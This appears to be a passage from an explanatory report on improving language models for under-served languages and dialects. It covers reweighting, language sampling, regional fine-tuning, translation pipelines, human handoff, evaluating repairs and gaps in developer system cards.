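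Worst-group training minimises the average error of whichever group currently has the highest error. As that group improves, training shifts towards another. This suits a developer that cares most about worst-group performance, but it can go wrong if a group's error is high because its labels are wrong or its questions leave out necessary facts, since training then keeps focusing on errors it can't remove.

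Rolf and colleagues tested importance weighting and worst-group training on data with many different mixtures of groups. On the two image tasks, worst-group training reduced the groups' errors more than importance weighting did, and sometimes lowered the overall error too. They did not try worst-group training on the other three datasets. There, importance weighting made little difference in predicting incomes or who would complete an online course, and it increased the error in predicting book ratings.

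Both methods helped most when one group had hardly any data, and much less when the mix of data was already good. The composition of the data affected performance more consistently than either method. All the tests used classifiers, but there is reason to expect the same of language models, because reweighting the training text can't add facts or phrases that it lacks.

### Showing a model scarce languages more often

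Developers of multilingual models usually adjust how often each language appears in training. A common method raises each language's share of the text to a power below 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. If two languages make up 99% and 1% of the text and the power is 0.3, then 0.99^0.3 ≈ 0.997 and 0.01^0.3 ≈ 0.251, so the smaller language gets 0.251 ÷ 1.248, or about 20% of the training.

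The extra share has to come from repeating text. The table assumes a collection of 100 billion tokens, training on 100 billion tokens in total, and the earlier formula for repeated text with λ = 0.5.

| Power | Smaller language's share | Passes through its text | What those passes are worth in new text | Tokens left for the larger language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1.0 billion | 99 billion |
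| 0.7 | 3.9% | 3.9 | 2.5 billion | 96 billion |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 9.1 | 3.0 billion | 91 billion |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20 | 3.0 billion | 80 billion |

Under these assumptions, a power of 0.7 gets most of the possible gain and takes only 3 billion tokens from the larger language. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 takes another 11 billion and barely helps the smaller language. To avoid this waste, Longpre and colleagues trained many of their models with UniMax, a method that divides training as evenly as it can between languages but limits how many times it repeats any text.

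### Adapting an existing model to a region

Continued pretraining means training a finished model further on text in the languages it handles badly. This takes much less compute than starting again, at least for small amounts of text, and Longpre and colleagues worked out a formula for when training from scratch becomes more efficient. Universities and small companies use this method to build regional models, such as the Afrique models for African languages.

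A regional model can be worse than the model it was built from. Belay and colleagues tested models as tutors for English speakers learning one of ten African languages. GPT-5.2 graded their answers on instruction following, teaching quality, accuracy and clarity.

| Model family | Base model | Adapted to African languages | Base model trained on tutoring dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 58.5 | 33.4 | 69.9 |
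| Gemma, 12 billion parameters | 59.9 | 32.3 | 65.9 |

Even a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 50.7, far above the adapted models. Belay and colleagues suggest that the extra training contained a lot of code, mathematics and synthetic text, and that it prepared the models to work in African languages, whereas the tutoring was in English. The adapted Gemma model's scores range only from 30.8 in Lingala to 33.3 in Igbo, which points to a general loss of skill at explaining or following instructions more than to poor knowledge of any one language.

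The improvement from tutoring dialogues is probably real but hard to measure. Gemini wrote the test answers by the same process as the training dialogues, so the models may have gained partly by learning Gemini's style. The improvement also benefits English speakers who want to learn Hausa, and the test doesn't show whether a Hausa speaker who needs help with a form would get better answers.

The experiment also suggests that preference ratings by Creole speakers may achieve little until the model has been trained on enough Creole. Training the Llama model only to prefer better answers over worse ones raised its overlap with reference answers from 25.5 to 25.9 on a 100-point scale. Training it only on good dialogues raised the score to 28.5, and following that with preference training raised it to 30.0.

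#### Giving a language its own tokens

A developer can build a new tokenizer from a sample with more text in neglected languages, or add entries to an existing one and then continue pretraining. Either change is more certain to reduce cost and delay than to improve answers. The model has to learn a separate list of numbers for each new entry. In a model that uses 4,096 numbers per token, 100,000 new entries add about 410 million parameters, or twice that if it keeps separate lists for input and output. Longpre and colleagues found that a multilingual vocabulary made training less efficient even for models that learned only one language.

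A larger context window is a simpler remedy for some of the harm from long token counts. Caciolai and colleagues first ran most of their open-weight agents with a window of 131,000 tokens, which up to 44% of runs in Hindi, 34% in Japanese and 20% in Mandarin overflowed. They reran the tasks that had failed for this reason with each model's largest window. Any company that runs such a model can do the same if it has enough memory.

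A general price cut, such as the one in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), lowers everyone's bill but leaves the ratio of costs between languages unchanged.

### Training on dialects and different kinds of user

To repair a fault like Rufus's trouble with missing verbs, a developer can take questions with known good answers, rewrite them in several dialects and train the model to give the same answers. Rewriting 10,000 questions in five dialects gives 60,000 examples, including the originals. Multi-VALUE, the paper that introduced the rewriting program used in the Rufus audit, also proposed using the program for this purpose and found that such training made older models handle dialects better.

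The model may learn only the program's version of a dialect. If the developer then tests the model with questions from the same program, the results will look good even if real speakers get no better help. The training answers should stay in the style that users want, which is often standard English.

The same method could reduce needless refusals. The developer would attach different user biographies to the same question and reward the model for answering every version equally well. But if every example rewarded identical answers, the model might learn to ignore what users tell it, such as which country's law they need. The training set must therefore include questions where a detail about the user should change the answer.

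### Translating the question into English

An assistant can translate a Creole question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. This requires no retraining, and the user benefits from whatever the model learned from English text. But each translation can introduce a mistake. If the assistant answers 90% of questions correctly in English and each translation keeps the meaning 95% of the time, about 81% of Creole questions get a correct answer (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95), compared with 75% when the assistant answers directly in Creole. If each translation keeps the meaning only 90% of the time, the figure falls to 73%, which is worse than answering directly.

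Published results for translation are mixed. Wizwand's *Multilingual Language Understanding on MMLU ProX-Lite* lists exam scores for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, with and without a translation step. Translation raised the score in Arabic from 74.1 to 77.8 and in Korean from 73.9 to 76.3, but lowered it in Japanese from 77.4 to 76.0. The English score also rose, from 77.4 to 78.2, although English questions should need no translation, so differences of about a point are probably noise.

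Multiple-choice questions also avoid half the difficulty of translation, because nobody has to translate a long answer back. Caciolai and colleagues translated carefully, and built a table of recurring names to keep each one consistent throughout a task, but faulty translation still made an estimated 6.4% of the tasks impossible. Having a second model review the translations roughly doubled the time and changed fewer than 9% of the passages, almost always for style.

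They were translating out of English, but translating into English can also cause errors. A translator of the earlier Mandarin request would have to choose between "delete my contact" and "delete my contacts", and the translation would give the assistant no sign that it should ask which one the user meant. A safer design gives the assistant both the original and the translation.

### Handing the user to a person

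When an assistant is likely to be wrong, it can pass the question to someone who knows the subject and speaks the user's language. Suppose Creole speakers ask 1,000 tax questions, and the assistant would get 250 wrong. It passes on the 300 it rates most likely to get wrong, which include 180 of those 250, and human advisers answer 95% of the 300 correctly. That leaves 85 wrong answers, 70 from the assistant and 15 from the advisers.

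If an adviser costs $20 a question, the service costs $6,000. In the earlier tax example, a wrong answer cost a Creole speaker $448 on average (70% × 80% × $800), so users would save about $74,000. But the company pays for the advisers and doesn't receive the savings, which may be why so few products work this way.

The arrangement fails if the assistant can't detect when its answers are likely to be wrong. A model that gives wrong answers in Creole with high confidence will refer the wrong questions to the advisers. The arrangement also fails if the advisers speak only English, or take three days to reply while Dana gets an answer in seconds. A group whose questions nearly always go to a queue gets fewer wrong answers but waits longer for a reply.

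### How to check a repair

A developer should test a repaired model on questions that nobody used while making the repair. A team that keeps adjusting a model until it passes 200 tax questions may have only taught it those 200 answers. Comparing the new score with the old one can also make a useless repair look successful. In the earlier example of forty equally well-served groups, the lowest measured accuracy was about 68% purely by chance, when the true figure was 80%. If a developer repairs the model for that group and retests it on new questions, the score will probably rise by about 12 points even if the repair did nothing.

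To check that the repair worked, the developer should put fresh questions to both the old and the new model. If the new model includes other changes, the developer should also test a version with those changes but without the repair. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%, the developer needs about 1,100 questions for each version, or somewhat fewer if both answer the same ones.

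Native speakers should write some of the questions and grade a sample of the answers, because translated tests and automatic graders are unreliable. The sample must be large enough for the system's intended use. Belay and colleagues had native speakers check 100 samples in each language. If a reviewer finds no serious mistakes in 100 answers, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 3%, which may be acceptable for a language exercise but not for advice about medicines.

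#### Who gained and who lost

A smaller gap doesn't show that the badly served group is better off. The table compares two invented repairs.

| | English | Creole | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| After adding Creole text | 91% | 83% | 8 points |
| After repeating the old Creole text | 84% | 76% | 8 points |

Both repairs cut the gap to 8 points. Adding text did this by helping Creole speakers, but repetition did it mainly by hurting English speakers, so repetition is open to the levelling-down objection.

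Averages can also hide people whom the repair missed. Suppose a fifth of Creole speakers have little schooling and get correct answers 60% of the time, while the others get them 79% of the time. If a repair raises the figure for the others to 88% and does nothing for those with little schooling, the Creole average rises from 75% to 82%. The developer can report good progress, even though the people with the worst service are no better off and are now further behind other Creole speakers.

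Checking what kinds of failure remain can show which repairs are worth trying. In the tests by Caciolai and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7's failure rate was 17.0 points higher in other languages than in English. Taking the wrong number of actions, such as deleting two contacts instead of one, accounted for 10.6 of those points, and the wording of its replies for 6.2. Hardly any came from wrong quantities, so extra arithmetic training would have done little to narrow the gap. Teaching the agent to ask before acting on an ambiguous request might have helped.

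Cost and delay also need retesting. GPT-5.4 used its software tools 22% more often in other languages than in English, and 41% more often in Hindi. A repair that raised the model's accuracy by making it search even longer would give Hindi speakers better answers but a longer wait.

### What developers report

Outsiders depend on developers to publish such results, mostly in system cards, the safety and capability reports that accompany new models. The latest cards contain little about which groups of users get worse help.

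Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an average accuracy of 94.0% on translated exam questions in 42 languages, and 93.0% on a test that covers ten Indian languages and English. The card includes the caveat that "output quality varies by language", but its section on multilingual performance has no score for any single language. An average of 94% could mean 94% in every language, or 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the other one. Anthropic lists scores by language on a separate documentation page, so it could add the lowest ones to the card without further testing.

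The card's three tests of bias and integrity cover elections, political even-handedness and stereotypes in question answering. None compares the help given to people who write in different dialects or have different levels of education.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not break down its health, safety or factual-error results by language. It reports separate results for only one group of users, people under 18, for whom OpenAI built tests in six areas, including eating disorders and self-harm. Those tests measure protection from harmful content rather than the quality of help, but they show that a developer can measure results for a particular group. OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o gave more detail about languages, including tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba that the company had developed with outside researchers.

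OpenAI's test of factual errors has another weakness for this purpose, because it uses conversations in which ChatGPT users reported a mistake. People who can't check an answer will rarely report that it's wrong. If Marie files as single and never learns the advice was wrong, her conversation won't be in the test.
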